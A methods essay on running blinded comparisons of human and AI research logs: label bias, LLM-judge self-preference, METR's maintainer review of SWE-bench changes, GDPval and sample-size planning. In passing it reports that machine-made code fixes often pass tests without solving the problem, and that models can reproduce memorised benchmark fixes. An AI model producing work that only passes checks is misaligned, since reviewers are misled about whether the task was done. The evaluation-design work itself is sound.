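|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 | +0.40 |
| AI-written | 0.51 | 0.54 | +0.03 |
| AI-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 | +0.55 |

AI-written abstracts scored 0.14 higher than human ones when the source was hidden and 0.23 lower when it was disclosed. This suggests a label effect of about −0.37. The estimate is rough because different people rated the abstracts in each condition and there were only about 35 in each.

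Disclosing authorship raised trust in human abstracts and hardly changed trust in AI-written ones, which looks more like favouritism towards humans than aversion to AI. But disclosure raised trust in AI-edited abstracts the most, so readers may partly have disliked not knowing how an abstract was written. Distinguishing favouritism from aversion requires a group of graders who see no label, which the basic two-by-two design lacks.

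In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), readers chose between human and AI passages in various literary styles, and one group saw no labels. Readers picked the AI passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with true labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. Swapped labels raised the AI share by 6.2 percentage points, and true labels lowered it by 7.5 points, which turned a slight preference for AI work into a slight preference for human work.

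The largest body of evidence comes from creative writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 people, who consistently rated writing lower when they believed an AI had produced it or helped to. They did so partly because the writing seemed less authentic, and authenticity should matter less when graders judge a decision about which experiment to run.

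None of these experiments used research logs, and Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026, *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*) know of no study that tests whether a statement about AI use alone changes a human reviewer's rating of a scientific paper. Graders of research logs will probably be AI researchers who use AI every day, like the Microsoft engineers, which is a reason to expect a small label effect. But the Microsoft label described a person who had used AI as a tool, whereas an agent's log describes work with no person in charge. That could make the effect larger, so organisers should measure it with their own graders.

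Experiments that test how AI labels affect grades should use a mixed pool of human and AI logs. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an earlier experiment with identical profiles of Airbnb hosts. Labelling a profile as AI-written lowered trust only when readers believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. An experiment that labels every log as AI work might therefore miss the bias that a mixed pool creates.

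### Preferences for AI style

Without labels, the direction of the bias can depend on who the graders are. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers compared human and AI excerpts. When the AI models learned only from examples in their prompts, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing (odds ratio for choosing AI 0.13), while the other readers preferred the AI writing (odds ratio 1.82).

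The trained readers may have seen faults that the others missed, or they may have learned to value a particular style. We cannot tell which from preferences alone. The same problem arises if experienced researchers and doctoral students disagree about AI logs.

Blinded scientific reviewers seem to have weaker preferences between human and AI writing. In Hazra and colleagues' experiment, people edited human or AI abstracts before other experts voted to accept or reject them. Whether a human or an AI wrote the original made no difference to the votes, though the editing may have removed some of what reviewers dislike about AI writing.

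Organisers can test for a style preference by rewriting a log in a different style without changing its decisions. If an AI-style version of a human log scores 3.8 and the original scores 3.5, graders are giving 0.3 points for style. This works for wording and layout, but not for planning habits, because changing the plan also changes the quality of the decisions.

The planted errors used to test the rewriting can also show whether graders favor human or AI work. If graders deduct a full point for an error in human logs but only half a point for the same error in AI logs, they are more lenient with AI work. The logs should be similar in other ways, since an error can do more damage to one project than to another.

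### Language models that prefer AI work

Language models are cheap graders, but many favour AI work even when nothing labels it as AI. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people judged human and AI stories largely equal, while a language model gave every AI story a perfect score for originality, creativity and several other qualities. AI reviewers also favoured AI work in Liu and colleagues' test of research proposals, scoring it almost a point higher than human work.

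The evidence is weaker for work that people and AI produced together. For *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) collected 70 one-page research proposals from student teams, about half of whom worked with AI. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.13 points higher on average than the others, while human reviewers gave both groups the same average score.

The right test of bias is whether GPT-4.1's score gap between the two groups of teams is larger than the human graders' gap. The difference between the gaps is 0.13 points (p = 0.059), so it could be chance. The two groups also worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases, so GPT-4.1 may have scored some teams higher because of their questions.

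Choosing a grader from a different company may not remove bias toward AI work. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed an earlier study of this bias and found that models share a preference for AI text but have no detectable extra preference for their own.

### Language models that prefer their own work

A model may score its own work highly because that work is better, so measuring its preference for its own work requires several graders and several agents. For example, models A and B could each grade logs from agents built on A and agents built on B.

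| Agent | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| B | 3.8 | 3.5 |

Graders A and B both score agent A 0.4 points higher than agent B, so agent A's logs are probably better, and grader A's higher score for its own agent is probably not favouritism. Now suppose grader B had instead given its own agent 3.9, the same score it gave agent A. The gap between the agents would then be 0.4 points in grader A's scores and zero in grader B's. If both graders favour their own agent equally, each adds half of this difference, or 0.2 points, to its own agent's score.

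Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten models for bias in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Each model repeatedly chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, and all ten scored every selection from 1 to 7. The models wrote no text, so the judges had no writing style to recognise.

Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points above the others, but nearly every other model also ranked Kimi's among the best. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each grader, Chae and colleagues found that models scored their own work 0.003 points higher on average (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06). This average excludes two models that gave almost everything the same scores. Including them raises it to 0.18 points.

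### How labels affect language models

Chae and colleagues then ran a two-by-two experiment. They paired one of a model's own selections with one of another model's that it had scored almost equally when neither was labeled. The model then scored both again, once with the label "your own selection" and once with the label "another language model".

| Who made the selection | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's |
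|---|---|---|
| The grader or another model | 4.9 | 4.5 |

The averages round to the same figures for both sources. The label effect was 0.43 points and the true source made no significant difference, as we expect with pairs of equal quality. Most of the models raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's.

A follow-up with 90 AI-written research proposals, scored from 1 to 10, found a smaller label effect of 0.20 points on the overall score. The label raised novelty scores by 0.24 points but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. Reporting only an overall score could hide opposite biases like these.

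These labels compared one AI system with another. To test human and AI labels, Leysen and colleagues took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and changed only the section stating how the authors used AI. Six AI reviewers rated the versions from 0 to 10. No reviewer gave significantly lower ratings when the section described AI help with writing, code or research than when it said the authors had used no AI.

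The results changed when the statement described AI doing the research. When it said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, Gemini 4 Argon lowered its rating by 0.48 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 0.19. When it said that AI had done everything, all six reviewers gave significantly lower ratings. These lower ratings are a good reason not to apply the Microsoft result to the logs of independent agents.

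The agent penalty was smaller in all five language models when they had to write a review before rating. Argon's penalty fell from 0.48 to 0.32 points. Asking a grader to assess the evidence before scoring may therefore reduce the label effect, though it did not remove it.

So a model can prefer unlabelled AI work but penalise work labelled AI. In an openly labelled study, these biases could cancel out and make the grader look fair.

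### How much bias imperfect blinding leaves

If blinding works only partly, some graders will suspect that a log came from an AI and let that affect its score. We can estimate the remaining bias by assuming that a guess of "AI" changes a score as much as an AI label does.

Let L be the label effect. Let a be the share of AI logs that graders judge to be AI, and let h be the share of human logs that they judge to be AI. Suspicion changes the average AI score by L × a and the average human score by L × h. Subtracting one from the other gives the bias in the comparison:

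remaining bias = L × (a − h)

Liu and colleagues' human reviewers judged 79% of the AI proposals and 28% of the human proposals to be AI. With the invented label effect of −0.4, the remaining bias is −0.4 × (0.79 − 0.28), or about −0.2. If the true difference in quality is −0.3, the blinded study would measure a gap of about −0.5, and an openly labelled study would measure −0.7. Blinding can therefore remove about half of the bias even when reviewers often identify the source correctly.

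If every grader makes a guess, a − h equals both the simple blinding index and the average of the two separate indices, so organisers can take it directly from the blinding test.

Organisers can use published label effects to estimate how much bias to plan for. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the effect of 0.31 standard deviations in Acar and colleagues' experiment would be about 0.25 points. If graders guessed the source of each log as accurately as Liu and colleagues' reviewers did, a bias of about 0.13 points would remain after blinding. The Microsoft result suggests a bias close to zero.

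The assumption that a guess acts like a label is doubtful. A grader with a weak hunch may hardly change the score, and a grader who first thinks about the source when the organisers ask has already given the score. In both cases the formula overstates the bias. It could understate the bias if graders trust their own suspicions more than a label.

One improvement is to ask graders for the probability that each log came from an AI. If their answers average 65% for AI logs and 45% for human logs, the difference is 0.2 and the estimated bias is −0.08. This assumes that a half-convinced grader applies half of the label effect, which is more plausible than assuming that every grader is certain of their guess.

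### Estimating the label effect without false labels

The two-by-two design requires organisers to lie to some graders, who may stop believing the labels if they notice one that is obviously wrong. Organisers can avoid this by giving some graders true labels and others no labels. With perfect blinding, the label effect is the gap in the openly labelled group minus the gap in the blinded group. In the invented example, this is −0.7 − (−0.3) = −0.4.

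If blinding is imperfect, the blinded group's gap already includes some of the label effect, so the subtraction underestimates the size of that effect. Organisers can correct this by dividing the result by 1 − (a − h). With the guess rates above, the blinded gap is about −0.5 and the subtraction gives −0.2. Dividing that by 0.49 gives −0.4 again.

This method needs no deception, but it assumes that graders' guesses about authorship affect their grades as labels would. It also becomes unreliable when graders recognise most logs, because organisers then divide a small, noisy difference by a number close to zero. Organisers can get a more direct estimate by putting false labels on a small set of logs, provided they explain the deception afterwards.

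### Why adjusting scores for guesses can mislead

Skipping the label experiment and comparing only logs for which graders made the same guess can erase a real difference in quality, because poor work makes some graders suspect an AI.

Suppose good logs score 4 and poor logs score 2, and that 60% of the AI logs are poor but only 40% of the human logs are. The AI average is 2.8 and the human average is 3.2, so the real gap (AI minus human) is −0.4. The graders have no bias, but after scoring they guess that every poor log came from an AI and every good one from a person.

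The graders gave a 2 to every log they guessed was AI and a 4 to every other log, whoever produced it. Logs with the same guess therefore show no gap between humans and AI, so adjusting for the guess removes the whole difference in quality. The adjustment also produces an estimated label effect of −2, although a label would have had no effect on these graders.

Readers in Akpinar and colleagues' study made guesses of this kind. One thought a human abstract might be AI-written because it was "not good academic writing". Another credited an AI abstract to a well-educated researcher because it was so clear. Organisers should therefore use guesses to calculate a − h, but measure the label effect in an experiment that assigns labels at random. Even a − h can reflect quality as well as recognition, so organisers should treat the estimated bias as a range and not subtract it from the result as an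 exact figure.

### The case for telling graders the source

Blinding could let serious errors through, because people and agents tend to make different mistakes. A grader who knows that an agent wrote a log can check whether the agent invented data or described an experiment it never ran, while one who knows that a person wrote it might check for copying errors or missing notes.

Some evidence suggests that labels change what reviewers check. Bertram and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten students and found that they spent more effort on the tests when a code change was labelled as machine-made, and more on the code itself when it was labelled as human-made. This is sensible if machine-made fixes often pass the tests without solving the problem. However, the study was tiny, and the extra attention did not make the students' decisions more accurate.

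Knowing the source may also make graders lower a score without checking the work. Leysen and colleagues argue that a reviewer who doubts AI work should examine its evidence, code and data, but their AI reviewers lowered the ratings without doing so. Human graders may also make less effort. In *When AI Does the Work*, Milanova and Wang (2026) gave people in the United States and the Netherlands identical slogans for public health campaigns. Attributing the slogans to AI changed how much effort people were willing to put into the task.

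A shared checklist of typical human and agent errors offers much of the benefit of knowing a log's source without revealing it. Graders can check every log for all of these errors. If they look for invented data only in AI logs, they will miss any that a person made up.

Organisers can also have graders score each log blind, then score it again after learning its source. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) used this procedure for general writing. Readers rated a text, learned what share of it AI had supposedly generated or edited, and answered the same questions again.

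Graders should finish scoring all the research logs blind before they learn the source of any log. Otherwise they will learn what the agent's logs look like and recognise later ones. The organisers should lock the blind scores and use them for the main comparison, so that scores given after the sources are revealed cannot change it.

A change in score after disclosure may reflect either bias or an error the grader had missed, so graders should point to the evidence for any change. Suppose the average score of 40 AI logs falls from 3.3 to 3.0. In ten of the logs, graders report one new error and deduct a point for it, which accounts for 0.25 of the fall. If a second group of graders, still blind to the source, confirms six of those errors, 0.15 of the fall is justified and the other 0.15 may be bias.

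Some scores would change on a second reading anyway. Organisers can measure this by asking graders to rescore a few logs without revealing the source. Graders may keep their first score to seem consistent or unprejudiced, so a small change after disclosure is weak evidence that the label has no effect. The label experiment avoids this problem because each grader scores each log only once.

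## Mixing, assigning and scoring the logs

Once the logs are in a common format, the organisers decide which grader reads which log, in what order the logs are read, and how to estimate the difference between humans and AI from the scores. The best example of these choices is a study METR published in March 2026, in which software maintainers reviewed human and AI code changes without knowing the source. Code changes show only the end product of the work, but mixing and analysing them raises much the same problems as mixing and analysing research logs.

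### A blinded review by software maintainers

The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. An agent writes a change to fix each problem, and a program tests the result. METR wanted to know how many of the changes that pass would satisfy the people who run the projects.

It recruited four maintainers from three projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest), who covered 95 of the 500 problems. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the tests, and the other 31 were included to check whether good work can fail the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes, a random half of the original fixes, which the projects had accepted long before.

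METR uploaded each change to a private copy of the project as it stood when the problem arose. The reviews took place in waves, and no wave contained the same problem twice. The maintainers knew that some changes came from humans, but not which ones. For each change, they accepted it or asked for revisions, gave a reason, and estimated from 0 to 100% how close the change was to being acceptable.

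They accepted 68% of the human changes. Most of the rest came close, since human changes averaged 90% for progress and about 85% of them got at least 80%. METR infers that personal judgment plays a role in the last details, so it divides each agent's acceptance rate by 68% to get the agent's baseline-adjusted score.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points higher on the automatic tests than with the maintainers (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These two figures imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of problems and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. The calculation counts every change that failed the tests as a rejection, which seems fair because the maintainers found a valid change among the failures for only 1 of 27 problems.

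Among changes that had passed the tests, the maintainers accepted roughly 40% of the AI ones and 68% of the human ones. METR warns against treating this as a fair comparison. The human developers had usually revised their work after feedback, while each model had one attempt. The human changes had also already passed one review, and the maintainers may have recognised some of them.

The models may have seen the human changes too. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. An agent that remembers a human fix will look more like a good human developer than it should.

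The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks, and METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI changes. Even so, the study was a large improvement on METR's *Research Update* (2025), in which staff reviewed one model's changes with no human baseline.

### How much a baseline of 47 can support

The human acceptance rate of 68% comes from 32 of 47 changes. The usual formula for a 95% interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), gives about 55% to 81%. An agent with a raw rate of 34% has a baseline-adjusted score of 34 ÷ 68 = 50%. Even if we knew the agent's own rate exactly, the interval for the human rate would give a score between 34 ÷ 81 = 42% and 34 ÷ 55 = 62%.

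The usual formula makes intervals too narrow in small samples. In simulations in *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 data points. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, which here runs from 54% to 80% and puts the agent between 43% and 63% of the human level. The choice of formula matters much less than the small sample of 47 changes.

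The agent's rate is also uncertain. If the 34% came from 95 problems, the interval for the baseline-adjusted score would depend on which uncertainties we include.

| Uncertainty counted | 95% interval for the adjusted score |
|---|---|
| Agent's rate only | 36% to 64% |
| Human baseline only | 42% to 62% |
| Both | 34% to 69% |

METR states that it counts only the uncertainty in the agent's rate, not in the human baseline. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide to intervals for ratios, calls this the zero-variance method and advises against it. In his simulations, it failed when the denominator had a larger relative error than the numerator. Here the standard error is 14% of the agent's rate and 10% of the human rate, so the problem is moderate. A small human baseline matters more as agents improve. For an agent with a 60% acceptance rate, the standard error would fall to about 8% of the agent's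 rate, and the human baseline would be the larger source of error.

The last row of the table uses Fieller's method, which Franz recommends. For each possible ratio r, the method calculates the agent's rate minus r times the human rate, and it keeps r in the interval if the result could plausibly be zero. For r = 0.6, the result is 0.34 − 0.6 × 0.68 = −0.07 with a standard error of 0.06, so the interval includes 60%. For r = 0.75, the result is −0.17 with a standard error of 0.07, so the interval excludes 75%.

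The small baseline also makes the 24-point gap uncertain. The gap would be about 16 points if the true human rate were 55%, and about 30 if it were 81%. Including this uncertainty raises the standard error from 2.7 to roughly 4.3. The tests clearly still overstate how many changes maintainers would accept, but the size of the overstatement is much less certain than METR reported. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to give the uncertainty of a human baseline for this reason.

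These intervals treat the human and AI rates as independent, which is not quite right when the same graders produce both. A strict grader lowers both rates, so part of the error cancels in the ratio. Organisers can allow for this by resampling whole tasks, with all their human and AI logs, and recalculating the ratio each time. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) resamples the numerator and denominator of its ratios together in this way, and reports a ratio only when the interval for the denominator excludes zero.

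That rule prevents absurd results, but Franz points out that if researchers publish only the ratios that look stable, the published intervals can contain the true value less than 95% of the time. This doesn't matter with a human baseline of 68%, which is far enough from zero, but it would on tasks so hard that most experts fail.

Ratios suit acceptance rates better than rubric scores. If humans average 4 and agents average 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, the baseline-adjusted score is 75%. If the organisers had numbered the same scale from 0 to 4, it would be 67%. The difference between the averages is one point either way, so organisers should report that difference as the main result for rubric scores. When they report a ratio, they should divide the overall averages rather than average a separate ratio for each task, because a task on which both human logs failed would require dividing by zero.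 These calculations assume an average human baseline. A baseline of the best human attempt per task, which Jaffe and Sherburn use, needs its own calculation.

### Choosing the mix

Human work made up only 14% of the changes that METR's maintainers reviewed, so a maintainer who assumed that every change came from an AI would have been right 86% of the time. With an even mix, that assumption would be right only half the time. An even mix also gives the most precise comparison for a fixed number of logs. With 32 logs, a split of 8 human and 24 AI makes the standard error about 15% larger than an even split does, if differences between tasks are small.

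A mix with more AI logs than human logs makes better use of a budget, because human logs cost much more. An expert attempt cost Jaffe and Sherburn $9,123, and an attempt by their best model cost $282. If two graders each spend two hours on a log at $119 an hour, the experts' average rate, about 3.6 AI logs per human log gives the most precise result for the money.

Organisers can give every grader equal numbers of human and AI logs, even when there are fewer human logs, by having more graders read each human log. With 8 human logs and 24 AI logs, for example, six graders could read each human log and two could read each AI log, which makes 48 gradings of each kind.

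Graders should not know the ratio of human to AI logs. A grader who knows that half of a batch of eight is human can find four AI logs and then label the rest human without judging them. It is enough to tell graders that the pool contains both kinds of log and that the proportion may differ between batches.

### Deciding who reads what

Each grader should read the logs in a separate random order, because graders often become stricter or more lenient as they go. If a grader's scores fall by 0.01 points with each log, reading 16 AI logs and then 16 human logs gives the AI an average advantage of 0.16 points. Agents finish sooner than people, so organisers should wait until they have all the logs before grading starts.

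Logs of the same task need particular care, because a grader who has read one log knows things that the researcher in the next log did not. In the example of sorted training data, one researcher might repeat the run three times and find that sorting helps. The grader would then think worse of another researcher who dropped the idea after one run, when nobody could yet have known the answer.

The simplest protection is to give each grader only one log per task. For example, with eight tasks, two human and two AI logs per task, and eight graders, each grader can read four human and four AI logs, and every log gets two graders. A strict grader then lowers four human and four AI scores by the same amount, which doesn't affect the difference between the averages.

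Each grader could instead read one human and one AI log of the same task. Comparing the two scores then cancels out the grader's strictness and the task's difficulty. But the grader reads the second log with hindsight from the first, so half of the graders should read the human log first to make hindsight affect both sources equally. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) kept matched human and AI documents in different reviewers' batches to prevent direct comparison. Separation seems better for research logs too, because hindsight is a serious problem when graders are scoring judgment.

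METR's waves were a compromise that let a maintainer see several versions of the same problem, but at different times. METR tested whether this mattered and found that acceptance rose by 1.6 percentage points per wave (standard error 3.7), which is compatible with no effect. But the 95% interval runs from −6 to +9 points per wave, which over the five steps from a first version to a sixth could add up to anything from a fall of 28 points to a rise of 44. The test can't rule out a large order effect, so it is safer to spread human and AI work evenly over the waves.

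Several graders should also score each task, so that the organisers can separate a project's standards from a grader's strictness. In METR's study, Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each. The scores from the tests and the maintainer differed by 23 points for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, and nobody can tell whether pytest has higher standards or had a stricter reviewer.

### Scoring one log at a time or choosing between two

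Graders can read two logs and choose the better one instead of giving each log a score. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare AI models with professionals in 44 occupations, such as nurses, lawyers and industrial engineers. The tasks took a professional about seven hours on average. Graders from the same occupation saw the request and the reference files, and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work.

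The main results cover 220 tasks. Each model did each task three times and three graders judged each result, giving each model nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in total. The best of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons.

That figure includes ties, so it is easy to misread as showing that the two are almost equal. If an AI and a human are equally good and 10% of comparisons are ties, the AI wins or ties 55% of the time. If each tie counts as half a win, the AI scores 50%.

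When graders choose the better of two logs instead of scoring each one, they don't have to agree on what a 3 means. A strict grader and a lenient one can choose the same log even if one would give the pair a 2 and a 3 and the other a 4 and a 5. Even so, two graders in *GDPval* agreed only 71% of the time. If every pair had a right answer and there were no ties, each grader would have picked the right answer about 82% of the time, and a majority of three graders would pick it about 92% of the time.

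When graders only choose the better log in each pair, the size of the difference is lost. Suppose AI logs are 0.3 points worse on average, and the gap varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 1.25 points. Graders would then choose the AI log about 41% of the time. Estimating such a small gap from choices takes about 57% more pairs than estimating it from scores, if the scores are normally distributed. Choices also don't show whether both logs were good or both were poor.

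Pairs are also harder to blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, but other clues remained. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. When graders know that one of two logs is human, they only need to decide which looks more like AI work. Under a standard model of such guesses, a grader who correctly classifies 70% of single logs would identify the AI log in about 77% of pairs. Including some pairs of two human logs or two AI logs makes guessing harder.

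Grading is also slow. Graders took an average of 109 minutes to judge a *GDPval* task for the first time. If every comparison took that long, evaluating one model would take experts about 3,600 hours. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reuses the method with an AI judge and balances which piece of work comes first, but the AI agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 comparisons.

For research logs, scoring each log separately seems better as the main measure than comparing logs in pairs. Two researchers who start from the same task soon get different results, so by the tenth experiment they are making decisions about different questions. A grader can still judge how good each decision was given the evidence at the time. Having graders also pick the better log in a few pairs is a useful check that their choices agree with the scores.

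### A model of the scores

The average human score minus the average AI score is a reasonable estimate of the difference, but its uncertainty depends on how the scores vary. A statistical model divides each score into parts:

score = overall average + task + source + source-by-task + researcher or run + grader + remainder

For example, if the overall average is 3.5, an agent's log might get a 3 because the task is hard (−0.2), AI logs generally score lower (−0.3), agents do relatively well on this task (+0.1), the run was lucky (+0.4), the grader is strict (−0.6), and something in the log happened to please this grader (+0.1).

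The organisers want to estimate the source term. They treat the tasks, researchers, runs and graders as samples from larger groups, which statisticians call random effects, so the interval around the estimate allows for the somewhat different answers that other tasks, researchers and graders would have given. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) fits a simpler model, with random effects for the dialogue and the person rating it, to separate strict raters from poor dialogues.

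Ignoring who gave each rating makes results look more certain than they are. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons of two AI models using real safety ratings. In one dataset, the same 123 people rated all 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings, a comparison of the models' accuracy had a p-value of 0.019 when the analysis ignored who gave each rating and 0.045 when it accounted for this. In a second dataset, separate groups of raters each judged a batch of 20 comments. Accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result by up to five times.

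A medical study shows how much individual graders can affect the result when there are only a few. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), four blinded raters scored AI and human work on 58 simulated cases. The AI led by an average of 1.35 points, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 1.54. Leaving out one rater at a time gave average leads between 1.10 and 1.60, which implies that the AI's lead ranged from 0.64 to about 2.1 points depending on the rater.

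The narrow interval applies to these same four raters grading new cases. If we treat them as a sample of possible raters, the interval for new raters is roughly 0.4 to 2.3. The AI is still ahead, but the size of its lead is far less certain. Had the lead been smaller, the choice of raters could have decided the result.

The same applies to METR's study, which resampled code changes but not maintainers. Its intervals describe how the study's four maintainers would judge similar changes. Other maintainers might be stricter or more lenient about AI work.

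### How many tasks, logs and graders

Organisers can use the model to plan a study. Let T be the number of tasks, m the number of logs per source on each task, and k the number of graders per log. Then the standard error of the difference between humans and AI is

√[(d² + 2r² ÷ m + 2g² ÷ (m × k)) ÷ T]

where d is the standard deviation of the true source difference across tasks, r is that of researchers or runs, and g is that of graders, including the remainder. The formula assumes a different researcher or run for each log, and independent gradings.

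The study has 8 tasks, two human and two AI logs per task, and two graders per log. If d is 0.3, r is 0.6 and g is 0.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, the formula gives √[(0.09 + 0.36 + 0.32) ÷ 8] = 0.31. The table shows what happens when the organisers change one thing at a time. The margin is the distance from the estimate to either end of its 95% interval, and it allows for the small number of tasks.

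| Design | Standard error | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 8 tasks, 2 logs per source, 2 graders | 0.31 | ±0.73 |
| 4 graders per log | 0.28 | ±0.65 |
| 4 AI logs per task, still 2 human logs | 0.27 | ±0.65 |
| Unlimited graders | 0.24 | ±0.56 |
| 16 tasks | 0.22 | ±0.47 |

Doubling the tasks helps most because it adds new researchers, new runs and new gradings at once. More graders can only reduce disagreement between graders. Even with unlimited graders, the study would have only 16 human logs, and the researchers who produced them may have been unusually good or bad.

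At the prices above, the first design costs about $166,000, including $146,000 for the human attempts and $15,000 for grading. Doubling the graders would add about $15,000, while doubling the tasks would add about $166,000. For about the same money as the first design, the organisers could run seven tasks with five graders per log, which would lower the standard error to 0.29. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) likewise found that, for a fixed number of ratings, using fewer items with more ratings each can make comparisons more reproducible. For research logs, the main reason to add graders is that they are cheap compared with researchers.

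Careful assignment can reduce the standard error without adding graders. Suppose the grader figure of 0.8 combines 0.5 for strictness and 0.62 for disagreement about individual logs, added as squares. If every grader reads four human and four AI logs, strictness cancels and the standard error falls from 0.31 to 0.28. Doubling the number of graders would reduce it by the same amount.

Reusing the same people raises the standard error, even when the number of logs stays the same. If four researchers each do four tasks, instead of 16 researchers doing one each, an exceptionally good researcher affects four logs. If lasting differences between people account for 0.4 of the 0.6, again adding squares, the standard error rises to 0.36.

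Scoring individual logs reliably takes more graders than comparing two groups. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark in which people rate drawings, calculates the number of graders needed from ρ, the correlation between two graders' scores for the same item. For the average score to have a reliability of at least 0.75, the number is 3(1 − ρ) ÷ ρ, rounded up. In the example, if all tasks are equally difficult, ρ is 0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.8²) = 0.36, so each log needs six graders. Two graders per log are enough for a group average, but too few to tell one researcher how good their decisions were.

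All these figures depend on guesses about d, r and g. A pilot with a few tasks can replace the guess for g with a fairly good estimate, since every log with two graders provides information about g. It will help little with d, which takes many tasks to estimate.

### "No difference found" and "no worse"

A study of this size will often find no significant difference between humans and AI, but that doesn't show that the agent's judgment is as good as a researcher's. If the AI logs average 0.1 points lower, with a margin of error of 0.73, the interval for the difference runs from −0.83 to +0.63, so the agent could be far worse than the humans or clearly better.

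*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compares how closely an AI judge and human reviewers each agree with expert ratings of the novelty of 98 research ideas. The difference in correlation was only −0.008, but the interval ran from −0.30 to +0.25, and the paper rightly states that this does not establish equivalence. Samples of this size are common. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) reports that Si, Yang and Hashimoto's comparison of human and AI proposals had 49 proposals per group and found no significant difference in feasibility. With groups of that size, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.4 standard deviations either way.

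To show that agents are no worse, organisers must decide before the study how large a deficit would matter, which medical researchers call a non-inferiority margin. If the margin is 0.5 points, the whole interval must lie above −0.5. The results in this table are invented.

| AI minus human (95% interval) | Difference found? | Shown to be no worse by 0.5 or more? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (−0.8 to 0.6) | No | No |
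| −0.1 (−0.4 to 0.2) | No | Yes |
| −0.3 (−0.45 to −0.15) | Yes | Yes |
| −0.6 (−1.1 to −0.1) | Yes | No |

The third result may look contradictory. The agent is worse than the humans, but by less than the organisers had decided would matter.

Such a demonstration needs a much larger study. If agents and humans were truly equal, a study with two logs per source and two graders per log would need about 25 tasks for an 80% chance of ruling out a deficit of 0.5 points. Ruling out 0.3 points would take about 67 tasks and 134 human logs, which would cost more than $1.2 million at Jaffe and Sherburn's prices. Most organisers can't afford that, so they will have to use shorter tasks or accept a wider margin.

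Careless grading makes it easier to conclude that agents are no worse. Graders who give almost every log a 3 will produce a small difference between human and agent scores, with a narrow interval, whatever the quality of the logs. Organisers should check that the same graders mark down logs with planted errors. If the graders don't, a difference close to zero is no evidence that the agents' judgment is as good as the humans'.

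## What comparisons of human and AI research have found

No published study appears to have had experts grade full research logs from both people and agents without knowing who produced each. The blinded comparisons cover proposals and finished papers, and the studies of agents' logs include no human logs for comparison.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) comes closest to blinded grading of mixed human and AI logs. Its experts rank six attempts at one task from the transcripts and code, without being told which model made which attempt. Four attempts come from a model in training, one from Claude and one from Codex. The study uses the rankings to check two AI judges, so it keeps only tasks on which both judges' scores for the six attempts varied more than usual. These attempts are probably easier to rank than typical ones. Adding a human attempt in the same format to each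 set would provide the missing human baseline.

*SciΠvot* (2026) includes a human baseline for single decisions. Thirteen doctoral students and postdocs read the records of research projects they had not worked on and chose between two plans. A choice counted as correct if it matched the correction made by the project's senior researcher. The participants chose correctly in 182 of 248 cases, or 73.4% (a rough 95% interval is 68% to 79%), compared with 50% for guessing. Without this baseline, a model that scored 73% might look mediocre, though it would match these researchers. However, the participants could ask an AI assistant to explain the record, so the baseline does not measure unaided human judgment, and each correct answer was one senior researcher's opinion.

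### Ideas before and after anyone tested them

Early comparisons rated ideas before anyone had carried them out. In Si, Yang and Hashimoto's 2024 study, blinded experts rated AI proposals as more novel than human ones. The same researchers then recruited 43 people to carry out randomly assigned ideas from both groups. Each person spent more than 100 hours on a project and wrote a short paper, which other experts graded blind. Scores fell further for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on every measure. Zhong and colleagues say this narrowed the AI ideas' initial advantage.

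The follow-up is unusually fair because people carried out both the human and the AI ideas, so differences in coding skill could not favour either. The experts who read only the plans had rated the AI ideas too generously, which shows the limits of judging research from a plan. Those ideas came from a 2024 model, so the drop may be a different size for current agents.

### A blinded review of AI proposals and published papers

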